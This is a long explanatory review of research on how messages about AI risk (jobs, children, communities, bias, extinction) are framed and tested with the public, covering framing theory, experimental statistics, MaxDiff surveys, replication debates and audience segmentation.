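# Framing AI Risk for Different Public Audiences: Research on Messages About Jobs, Family, Community and Catastrophe

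## What framing is and how a message about AI risk is tested

Framing means emphasizing one aspect of an issue so that an audience takes the issue to be about that aspect. Researchers study how people respond when a warning about artificial intelligence (AI) focuses on lost jobs, harm to children, a nearby data center, biased decisions or human extinction. They use surveys, focus groups and experiments, which do not always produce the same results.

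Take one worry: that companies release powerful AI systems without knowing what those systems will do. Suppose a campaign wants voters to back a law that makes companies pass an independent safety test before release. It could write any of these messages:

- as a threat to jobs: "AI could take over your work before you have time to train for anything else. Make companies test it first."
- as a threat to children: "AI chatbots talk to children for hours with no adult in the room. Make companies test them first."
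- as a threat to human survival: "AI could escape human control and kill everyone on Earth. Make companies test it first."

The demand stays the same and the reason for it changes. That reason is the frame.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes the frame in a speaker's words from the frame in a listener's thoughts, which is whatever the listener sees as relevant to the issue. A framing effect occurs when the speaker's words change what the listener sees as relevant. For instance, people's opinion of a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear it described as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Druckman calls this an emphasis framing effect, because the speaker stresses some considerations over others.

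An equivalency framing effect is much narrower, because the speaker changes only the wording and not the facts, as when a label reads "97% fat-free" instead of "3% fat". The best-known case, which Druckman recounts, is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78% took the gamble. Support for the certain option was 50 points lower, although the outcomes were the same. An AI equivalent would be to tell some people that a disaster has a 10% chance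 of happening and others that it has a 90% chance of not happening.

The jobs, children and survival messages above differ in emphasis, as do most of the messages that campaigners want to compare, and this makes the results harder to interpret. Someone who believes that AI threatens jobs but doubts that it could kill everyone has good reason to respond differently to the two warnings. One message may also be better written than another. A single jobs message beating a single extinction message is therefore weak evidence about jobs and extinction messages in general. A careful tester writes several messages on each theme and keeps their length and tone similar.

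### The main families of message

Messages about jobs cover unemployment, the quality of work and the fear of being replaceable. Messages about children and relationships cover chatbots that harm young users and AI companions that replace friends or partners. Messages about local communities cover the data centers that run AI systems, which may be built near homes and schools and raise electricity bills. Messages about bias and discrimination cover unfair treatment by automated systems, often of people who already have little power. All of these are mainly about present-day harms, which people can already see or easily imagine in their own lives. Catastrophe messages are about mass death or the permanent loss of human control over AI. Writers usually call the risk of human extinction "existential risk."

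These types of message overlap in practice. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who read AI insiders' warnings of extinction on her phone while walking home from her children's elementary school. For her, a message about catastrophe was also about her children, a reaction that would be hard to classify in a survey that offers "children" and "extinction" as competing themes.

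Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues sort the public debate another way, by the position people take on AI as a whole. Their 2024 article in the journal Nature Human Behaviour, which Hertie School's *Understanding the effect of narratives about generative AI* (2024) summarizes, sets out four narratives about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and sound:

- The existential risk narrative warns that future systems could escape human control and even cause extinction.
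- The effective accelerationist narrative favors rapid development, on the view that the benefits are large and the risks minimal.
- The narrative of real, immediate societal risks gives current problems, such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access, priority over speculative ones.
- The balanced risks narrative calls for rules that deal with immediate and existential risks together.

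Gilardi and colleagues argue that commercial, political and other interests may lie behind any of these narratives, and they call for independent research into their origins. People who hear a warning about AI are also hearing the opposite case from someone else. This matters for experiments, which often show participants one message and no reply.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A campaigner who says that a message "works" may mean any of four things.

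| Outcome | A typical measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a message compelling | "Which of these messages is the most compelling?" | Whether the message changed anyone's mind |
| Being worried | "How concerned are you about AI and jobs?" | Whether the person wants a law about it |
| Supporting a policy | "Do you support compulsory safety tests?" | Whether the person will do anything to get one |
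| Acting | Signing a petition, giving money, joining a protest | Whether the person keeps at it |

Success on one of these measures is weak evidence of success on the next. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behavior. The effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where participants saw competing frames.

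The same gap appears in worry about AI and jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on employment. Yet focus group participants rarely linked the threat AI posed to their own jobs with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Some studies try to get closer to action by asking people what they would be willing to do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by an AI safety advocate, discusses a trial in which the research group Social Change Lab measured "willingness to act" among 3,467 British adults. A stated intention still falls short of an act, because it requires nothing more of the participant.

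Salience, a separate measure, is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. It can be low even when most people say they are worried. The survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In various polls, though, around 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI when asked about it. The ranking could have changed since the survey, which took place more than a year before the burst of extinction warnings in September 2026.

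Campaigners care about salience, the priority the public gives an issue, because it may influence politicians. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when salience is low, lobbyists and officials mostly settle the policy, whatever people tell pollsters. Most Americans already support government rules for AI, so on this view a campaign gains more by getting supporters to treat the issue as urgent than by converting opponents. An experiment that measures only support for rules would miss that gain.

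### Control groups and treatment effects

To find out whether a message has an effect, researchers need to know what people would have thought without it. They usually run a randomized experiment, in which a computer randomly assigns each participant either to see the message or to join a control group that sees nothing or reads something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics, prior opinions and everything else, so any difference in their answers comes from the message or from chance.

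Suppose a campaign shows its jobs message to 1,000 people, and 62% of them support compulsory safety tests. In a control group of 1,000 people who don't see the message, 58% support the tests. The treatment effect, which is the average difference between the groups, is 4 percentage points. If the campaign had surveyed only the people who saw the message, it might have credited the message with the full 62%, when nearly all of that support existed already.

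Luck could still account for the 4 points. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one random draw to another, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% interval from about -0.3 to 8.3 points. The result is compatible with a message that does nothing and also with one that raises support by 8 points. It would be wrong to report that the message failed, and just as wrong to report that it worked. With 2,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between about 1 and 7 points, which excludes zero.

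Comparing two messages is even harder. Suppose another 1,000 people see the extinction message and 60% of them support the tests. The jobs message is ahead by 2 points, but the interval around that lead runs from about -2.3 to 6.3 points. The campaign would need roughly 4,600 people per message for the interval around a 2-point lead to exclude zero. Many disagreements over which AI warning is best concern gaps of about this size.

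Without a control group, researchers can mostly only guess whether a message changed people's views. Fortune (2026) reported in April that constant warnings about jobs, electricity bills and danger to children had led a growing number of Americans to reject AI. It cited an NBC News poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. The explanation is plausible, but the whole country had heard the warnings and had also been using AI products, so the poll cannot separate the effect of the messages from the effect of experience.

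Other common methods also lack a control group. In maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from small sets, and in a dial test they turn a dial to show approval as they listen. Both measure people's reactions to a message, the first outcome in the table. Experiments have a different weakness, because participants are typically paid to read a short text once and answer questions minutes later.

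### How the dispute arose

The argument over which AI risks to talk about became public in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

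Two months later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement that set the terms of the dispute. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organizers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Their press release also called for action on harms that people were already feeling, but the statement did not mention those harms.

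Critics said that warnings of extinction distract from present-day harms. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in Nature, also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which benefits technology firms, and that a narrow group of executives and technologists ends up running the conversation. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, replied that people could discuss both kinds of danger. Researchers have since tested the claim about distraction by experiment. If it is right, people who read an extinction warning should care less about bias or job loss than a control group does. Survey experiments cannot settle who gains from the warnings or whose voice goes unheard.

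Some of the people most worried about catastrophe have recently changed their approach. For a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Then the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, concluded that campaigns should begin with jobs and children. They hope that everyday harms will prompt laws requiring testing and independent audits, which would also guard against catastrophe, though they concede that politicians might pass only age limits for chatbots.

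AI policy commentator Anton Leicht warns in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the plan could backfire. Leicht thinks a movement about everybody's concerns would end up dropping existential risk from its agenda, and that crowd-pleasing demands such as a halt to data centers may be poor policy. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups with organized supporters will shape the result.

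The turn is far from complete. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has backed videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Others refuse to choose between existing and future harm. Evan Greer directs Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has campaigned against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare. In the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Greer demanded regulation of both kinds of harm.

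### Who pays for the research

Much of the evidence on this comes from organizations that advocate a position on AI. Seismic signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, together with the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, a labor institute and several family and religious groups. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The other side has far more money. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI super PACs (American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer.

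A sponsor can bias a result without falsifying anything. It can write a vivid message for the theme it favors and a dull one for the rival, choose the outcome on which its message does best, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. Preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, makes it harder to pick the outcome afterwards. It doesn't prevent a badly written rival message, so readers need to see the exact wording. The direction of a bias is also not always easy to guess. Seismic's finding was bad news for a movement that had relied heavily on extinction warnings, which is some reason to trust the finding, but it also supports the strategy that Seismic's staff recommend.

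## Why everyday harms are expected to persuade better, and how well the theories hold

Trippenbach and colleagues advise beginning with jobs and children, partly for psychological reasons. They expect warnings of extinction to fail because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They expect messages about harms already in the news to benefit because people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Psychologists found all four effects in research on other subjects, and the evidence for them is uneven.

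### Fear of death

The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory in 1986. It holds that people manage the anxiety of knowing they will die by thinking well of themselves and believing in something that gives life meaning, such as a nation or a religion. A reminder of death should make them defend those beliefs harder, a response called worldview defense. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a slogan as bold as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then triggers these defenses, so most people dismiss it.

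In the usual experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, they all rate one essay praising their country and one criticizing it. Those who wrote about death should prefer the patriotic essay by a wider margin. Hundreds of studies have reported such effects, often from very small samples. The first test, from 1989, had only 32 participants, according to Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*.

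Larger tests have mostly failed to find the effect. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories repeated a well-known version of the experiment with more than 2,200 people. Some labs followed a procedure that experts on the theory had helped write, and the others designed their own without advice. Neither group found the effect. Overall, the people who wrote about death were 0.07 standard deviations more patriotic, with a 95% interval from -0.03 to 0.17. Klein and colleagues cautioned that the effect might still be real, because they had collected the data around the 2016 US presidential election, which at least one earlier terror management researcher had told them was a bad time to run the study.

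Defenders of the theory, including Pyszczynski, objected that the project's plan required at least 40 people per condition. When they counted only the labs that met this standard, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalyzed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. Most analyses gave evidence against the effect, which is stronger than failing to find it. Smaller replications by Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, also failed to find the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

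In *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), Chen, Benjamin and colleagues reviewed at least 643 studies of terror management theory and concluded that some reflect real effects, although many individual findings may be spurious. They advised anyone repeating the work to expect a correlation of only 0.18, which would mean that a reminder of death explains about 3% of the variation in people's answers. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggested that the same review could be "the nail in the coffin" for the theory.

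One part of the theory has held up. In a study of 3,447 people across 22 labs in 11 countries, Rife and colleagues confirmed that writing about death brings death-related words to mind more readily than writing about dental pain does. But the thoughts were weaker after a delay than immediately after the writing. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that supporters of the theory had assumed the reverse, that people suppress thoughts of death at first and the thoughts return later.

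Even if reminders of death reliably affected patriotism, that would be little evidence of how people respond to warnings about AI. Someone who believes that humans should run their own affairs might respond to an extinction warning by holding that belief more firmly, which would help the campaign. The stories that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, also remind people of death.

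Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behavior by scaring people, is more directly relevant, but it has not settled the question. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics say such messages trigger defensive reactions and rarely work, while supporters say they improve attitudes, intentions and behavior. The kind of fear may matter. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, surveyed 418 people in Britain and found that those who felt more fear supported climate policy more, while those who felt more dread supported it less. They measured emotions without trying to change them, so the emotions may not have caused the differences in support.

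### Exponential growth

People tend to extend a trend in a straight line even when it is accelerating. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that the length of the tasks it can do doubles every four months. The first doubling adds one hour, so someone who expects another hour every four months will predict seven-hour tasks two years from the start. The right answer is 64 hours, because two years contain six doublings.

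Trippenbach and colleagues cite two studies of the bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975, and a 2021 study by Schonger and Sele found it in highly educated people, even those who knew about it. Results so far apart in time are good reason to believe the bias is real. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that forecasts of very fast progress, such as the scenario *AI 2027*, feel unrealistic to the public.

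That is plausible, but it is a weak reason to prefer messages about jobs. A warning that AI will replace most office workers within five years depends on the same accelerating progress, so people should find it hard to believe too. The bias makes harms that have already happened easier to believe than any forecast, whether about work or survival.

### Personal relevance and vivid examples

The self-reference effect is the finding that people remember a word such as "stubborn" better after deciding whether it describes them than after thinking about its meaning in general. Rogers and colleagues reported this in 1977, and Symons and Johnson confirmed it in 1997 by combining the experiments done since. Trippenbach and colleagues take it to mean that people engage more with harms they can relate to their own experience. They argue that a parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived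 through an AI takeover.

The original experiments tested whether people remember personal messages, which doesn't show that those messages win support. Research on climate change helps a little. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people value and share information more when it seems relevant to them or to people close to them.

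The fourth effect is availability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of cases. For example, most people wrongly guess that K is more often the first letter of an English word than the third, because words that begin with K are easier to recall. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit over a chatbot. They say coverage of his death leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be.

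If this is right, messages about whichever harm has recently been in the news should persuade better, and after a serious accident that could be catastrophic risk. Fiction such as *The Matrix* and *Westworld* already gives people examples of AI takeover, but Trippenbach and colleagues worry that these make the danger seem like something out of a superhero film.

The explanations also conflict. If extinction is too abstract for people to connect with their own lives, it is hard to see why it would make them afraid of their own deaths. Some people might find it abstract while others fear death, but then campaigners would need to know how many react each way. A simpler explanation is that many people think AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls that found this, and disbelief alone could explain why extinction messages came last in their own ranking survey.

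They concede that their use of these theories is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for messages about AI. They call for controlled studies to test this.

### The counterexample of *The Day After*

*The Day After* is a television film about ordinary people in Kansas before and after a nuclear attack. ABC broadcast it on November 20, 1983, to more than 100 million people, according to Euronews (2023). Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that made an issue more salient. This is a problem for their case, because nuclear war threatens everyone and no viewer had lived through one. They reply that nuclear war was not remote from people's experience in 1983, because two cities had suffered nuclear attack, every schoolchild had seen the pictures, and millions of people remembered the bombing of the Second World War.

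The film's effect depended on what was measured. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports telephone surveys conducted on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after the film aired. The film did not transform opinions on weapons or nuclear war, and no new protest movement followed. Support for President Ronald Reagan rose, though many conservatives had feared it would fall.

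Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed people two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterward. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities. They also felt less able to make a difference and had less desire to survive a nuclear war. Many of these changes appeared even in people who had not watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attributed to the publicity around the film. World events are another possible cause, since the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

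The film's effect on a few viewers may have mattered more than its effect on the audience as a whole. Reagan saw it a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed." Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film contributed to a sharp change in the president's policy toward the Soviet Union, but told GBH (2023) that it had caused only a "nominal shift" in public opinion.

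The reply about living memory is only partly convincing. Most Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the war, and the bombed cities were in Europe and Asia. But viewers did know what a nuclear explosion looked like, and the historian Luc-André Brunet told The Open University that fear of war had been growing since the late 1970s. Both points fit availability better than self-reference. The Kansas setting suggests another possibility, that a film can make a catastrophe feel personal by showing it happen to people like the audience. To test the reply, researchers would need to compare viewers who remembered the war with younger ones.

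### Reframing climate change

Climate campaigners reasoned similarly years earlier that people unmoved by a global danger might respond to messages about health, jobs or their neighborhood. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this in two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read a case for climate policy based on the risks of climate change, economic benefits, stronger communities or health. The other three arguments did no better than climate risk at raising support for policy or willingness to act. Among people who doubted that climate change was serious, some estimated effects were negative, though not statistically significant.

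Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main argument, the opposite of what Trippenbach and colleagues recommend for AI. They suspected that people had heard so much about climate change that one more text could hardly change their minds. Opinions on AI may be easier to change because the public debate is newer. Earlier work was also more encouraging. In a 2012 paper mentioned by Climate Home News, a health message made people feel hopeful, although hope is not the same as support for a policy.

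Making the danger feel close has a small effect. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing the psychological distance of climate change strengthened belief in it the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased support for climate policy the most, by 2.6%. Stirring up negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information by 12.1%, the largest effect. None of the approaches got people to do more in a tree-planting task that took effort, and several made them do less. An alarming message about AI could likewise spread without leading anyone to act.

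### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the audience's own values. The theory is that liberals care most about preventing harm and ensuring fairness, while conservatives also care a lot about loyalty, authority and purity. Environmental campaigners usually talk about harm, so they may be failing to persuade conservatives. In 2013 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that a message describing pollution as contamination, which appeals to purity, largely closed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes.

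A much larger test has since supported the message but not the explanation. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel et al., 2026) compared ten messages with a control group in a sample of 13,544 Americans. A purity message raised concern about climate change by 2.47 percentage points, more than any other message. But Democrats and Republicans generally responded to the messages in similar ways. Of 90 tests for a difference between the parties, 12 were significant, and chance alone would produce four or five. A purity argument about AI might therefore work, but there is little reason to use it only with conservatives.

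### The size of persuasion effects

Most of the messages in the climate megastudy shifted attitudes by 1 to 4 points. None increased donations of real money, and the message that most increased belief in climate change, which told people that scientists agree about it, reduced donations by nearly 4 points. People who were already concerned tended to shift more than others. Voelkel and colleagues also found that the successful messages changed several things at once, including disgust, patriotism and personal relevance, so it was hard to tell which change had persuaded people.

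Political advertising has even smaller effects. In *The small effects of political advertising* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's favorability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

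Messages also backfire less often than campaigners fear. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that right-leaning people tended to start with lower estimates of how many scientists agree and corrected them more than left-leaning people did.

Effects are probably even smaller outside the laboratory, where audiences also hear from opponents. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, a climate framing researcher admits this about their own studies.

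If AI messages have effects similar to these, a good one might raise support by 4 points and a poor one by 1. An experiment with a few hundred people per message could easily rank the poor one higher.

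## Studies that ask people to rank messages and worries

Asking people which messages they prefer is much cheaper than running an experiment large enough to detect small effects, and it lets campaigners compare many messages at once. Trippenbach and colleagues base their advice to begin with jobs and children largely on a test of this kind. The test was a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

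The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative.

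### How MaxDiff turns choices into scores

Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 / 18).

When someone picks the most and least compelling of four messages, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons between pairs. Suppose the messages are about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and the person picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Jobs then ranks above the other three, and children and inequality both rank above extinction. Only the order of children and inequality remains unknown.

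The simplest score takes the number of times people picked a message as best, subtracts the number of times they picked it as worst, and divides by the number of times they saw it:

score = (best picks − worst picks) / times shown

With 1,063 respondents, each message appeared about 3,540 times. If people picked a jobs message as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, its score would be (1,200 − 600) / 3,540 ≈ 0.17. Scores range from −1, for a message always picked as worst, to 1, for a message always picked as best. Trippenbach and colleagues seem to use a score of this type, because they say an average of zero means people picked the messages as best and worst about equally often.

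MaxDiff makes people choose between messages, so they can't score them all alike. When people rate messages instead, some give everything four out of five, others give everything two, and many rate nearly every message highly.

The drawback is that the scores are purely relative. Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores across the whole list average zero however good or bad the messages are. If all 18 were excellent, some would still have negative scores. A high score also doesn't prove a strong preference, because a message that everyone liked slightly better than the others would score a perfect 1.

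### What people picked

Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did very well. The three messages about children scored more alike than those on any other theme, which suggests that the theme works regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised those scores, and they note that the test took place just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile attack.

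Respondents more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall.

Preferences varied with age. People aged 65 and over who had adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality. People aged 35 to 44 paid more attention than others to mental health. Women favored messages about children more than men did. These messages came second even among people without children. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

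Messages about existential risk ranked last in the sample as a whole, but not in every demographic group. The abstract calls the theme the lowest-performing "across all demographics," and Trippenbach and colleagues repeat this claim on the Centre for Future Generations' website. In the body of the paper, however, the theme is worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. A sample of this size would contain only about 120 people of that age, so chance could easily have moved the theme up or down a place.

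### Three sentences per theme

The main weakness of the test is that each theme had only three sentences, so the scores depend much more on which sentences the researchers happened to write than on who happened to take part. Each message was shown about 3,540 times, so chance differences in who took part would typically move a score by only 0.01 or 0.02.

The mental health theme, for example, had a lower average mostly because people strongly disliked one of its three messages, a story that read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two messages averaged zero, in the middle of the list. The theme's score is therefore weak evidence that Americans don't care much about AI and mental health.

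The same could be true of any theme. If messages on one theme typically differ by 0.15, the standard error of a three-message average is 0.15 / √3 ≈ 0.09, several times larger than the error from sampling people. Writing ten messages on each theme would reduce this error, but surveying another thousand Americans would not.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its tactic. Some of their messages stated a risk, while others appealed to consensus, pointed to what other people think or told a story. Messages about jobs and children did well whatever the tactic, and best when they stated a risk. This supports the conclusion for those two themes, but the therapist message is evidence against applying it to all six. Trippenbach and colleagues also list the small number of messages as a limitation.

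The test also included no messages about scams, deepfakes or data centers, so a campaign can't use it to judge whether messages about jobs would beat those.

### Preference without a control group

The test had no control group, so its results measure stated preference, not persuasion. Respondents were guessing what would make them act, and they had to pick a winner 15 times even if no message would get them to sign a petition. People who thought it was up to them to retrain, as many in the focus groups did, might well pick the jobs message every time and then take a training course instead. The test therefore can't support Trippenbach and colleagues' description of the results as "experimental validation" or their claim that the results reveal which topics "truly drive action."

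An average score can also hide a message that a minority loves. If people pick an extinction message as best 30% of the times they see it and as worst 40% of the time, it scores −0.10. A bland message that they pick as best 15% of the time and as worst 15% of the time scores zero and ranks higher, although the extinction message is the favorite twice as often. A campaign that wants broad support for a law should probably prefer the bland message, but one that wants a few thousand committed volunteers might do better with the extinction message and would need to see the best and worst picks separately.

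Despite these limits, ranking is a sensible way to cut 18 candidate messages to five or six before paying for an experiment. If people find a message unconvincing when they read it next to others, that is some reason to expect it to do badly elsewhere.

### Seismic's survey in five countries

The June 2025 Seismic survey that found AI low on the public's list of problems also asked about particular harms. Its press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (Seismic Foundation, 2025), leads with the finding that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. That three-point gap is too small to base a strategy on, because the two questions describe different kinds of harm and slightly different wording of either could have reversed the order.

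About a third of respondents said that AI in general made them hopeful about the future, a third were fearful and the rest were in between. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Wealthier people and men were more optimistic. According to the press release, women were "2.2 times more concerned" than men, but Seismic Foundation doesn't explain how it calculated that ratio.

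Seismic draws two conclusions from the same survey that are hard to reconcile. In its paper, AI has low salience, but in the press release, its founder, Sander Volten, says that "people actually do care about AI, as a matter of social importance." He attributes this to people expecting AI to worsen other things they care about, such as work and mental health. He could be right, but people can expect AI to worsen unemployment without wanting politicians to spend time on AI.

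*AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse," Futurion, 2026) reports a Swedish follow-up that used this approach. In March 2026, Futurion and Seismic asked 2,013 Swedes how serious various problems were and whether AI would improve or worsen each within five years. Respondents were more negative than people in the original five countries, and most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment. Women were more pessimistic than men on nearly every subject except unemployment, where, for both sexes, those who expected AI to make it worse outnumbered those who expected an improvement by about 30 percentage points. Health care was one of the few areas where Swedes expected AI to help.

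AI may also have risen on the public's list of concerns since 2025. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. The countries and the question differ from Seismic's, and asking about the next five years favors a technology people expect to grow. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that AI ranks as low as it did in June 2025.

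### The two recommended audiences

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend two groups to approach first, which they identified from the five-country survey rather than the message test. Respondents had placed themselves on 15 sliders, each between two opposed statements. The researchers used principal component analysis to combine questions whose answers tended to go together into a smaller number of scales, then used a clustering algorithm to sort respondents with similar views into 20 groups. They picked out five groups that were unusually worried about some aspect of AI, or about their own jobs, and unusually likely to take civic action.

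The first recommended group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, includes about 20 million people across the five countries. They are highly educated, follow the news and join protests much more often than average. They use AI eagerly but are twice as likely as other people to say it could soon do almost everything in their job.

The World Guardians represent about 31 million people. They are richer, slightly older and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. In this group, 57% worry about AI making decisions in war and 54% in politics. Sixty percent think AI has too little regulation, the highest share of any segment.

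The two groups together are roughly a tenth of adults in the five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues call them the easiest people to mobilize. That is a reasonable guess, since people who already protest and sign petitions are likely to do so again, but it is also partly circular, because civic activity was one of the reasons for choosing these groups. A clustering algorithm draws boundaries even where opinions vary gradually, so the groups are best read as sketches of a target audience. Seismic is open about that purpose, and in the press release Volten described the five groups as places where public opinion is "tinder-dry."

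The advice about audiences also fits poorly with the advice about messages. Jobs messages are a natural choice for the Tech-Positive Urbanites, but the World Guardians do not feel that their own jobs are especially at risk, and they group AI with climate change and other threats to society as a whole. Trippenbach and colleagues mention existential risk among the World Guardians' concerns, so warnings about catastrophe may work comparatively well with them. Finding out would require testing messages on this group separately.

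### The Clearer Thinking study

Clearer Thinking, which publishes tools and research on reasoning and decision-making, ran a smaller American survey in the same month as the message test, asking about worries rather than campaign messages. Travis M. writes in *Study Report* that 403 people, recruited through the organization's own online platform, rated 16 worries from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The worries appeared one at a time in random order.

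Misinformation ranked highest, with an average of 3.20, followed by scams (3.11), authoritarian control (3.05), job loss (2.80) and concentration of power (2.74). These averages come from a reader's comment on *What concerns people about AI*, a post introducing the study. Next, in order, were autonomous weapons, loss of human control, ideological bias, plagiarism, discrimination, inequality and secret use of AI. Superintelligence was 13th, low-quality AI content 14th and relationships with AI 15th. The possibility that AI itself might suffer came last by a wide margin and was the only worry with an average below 2.

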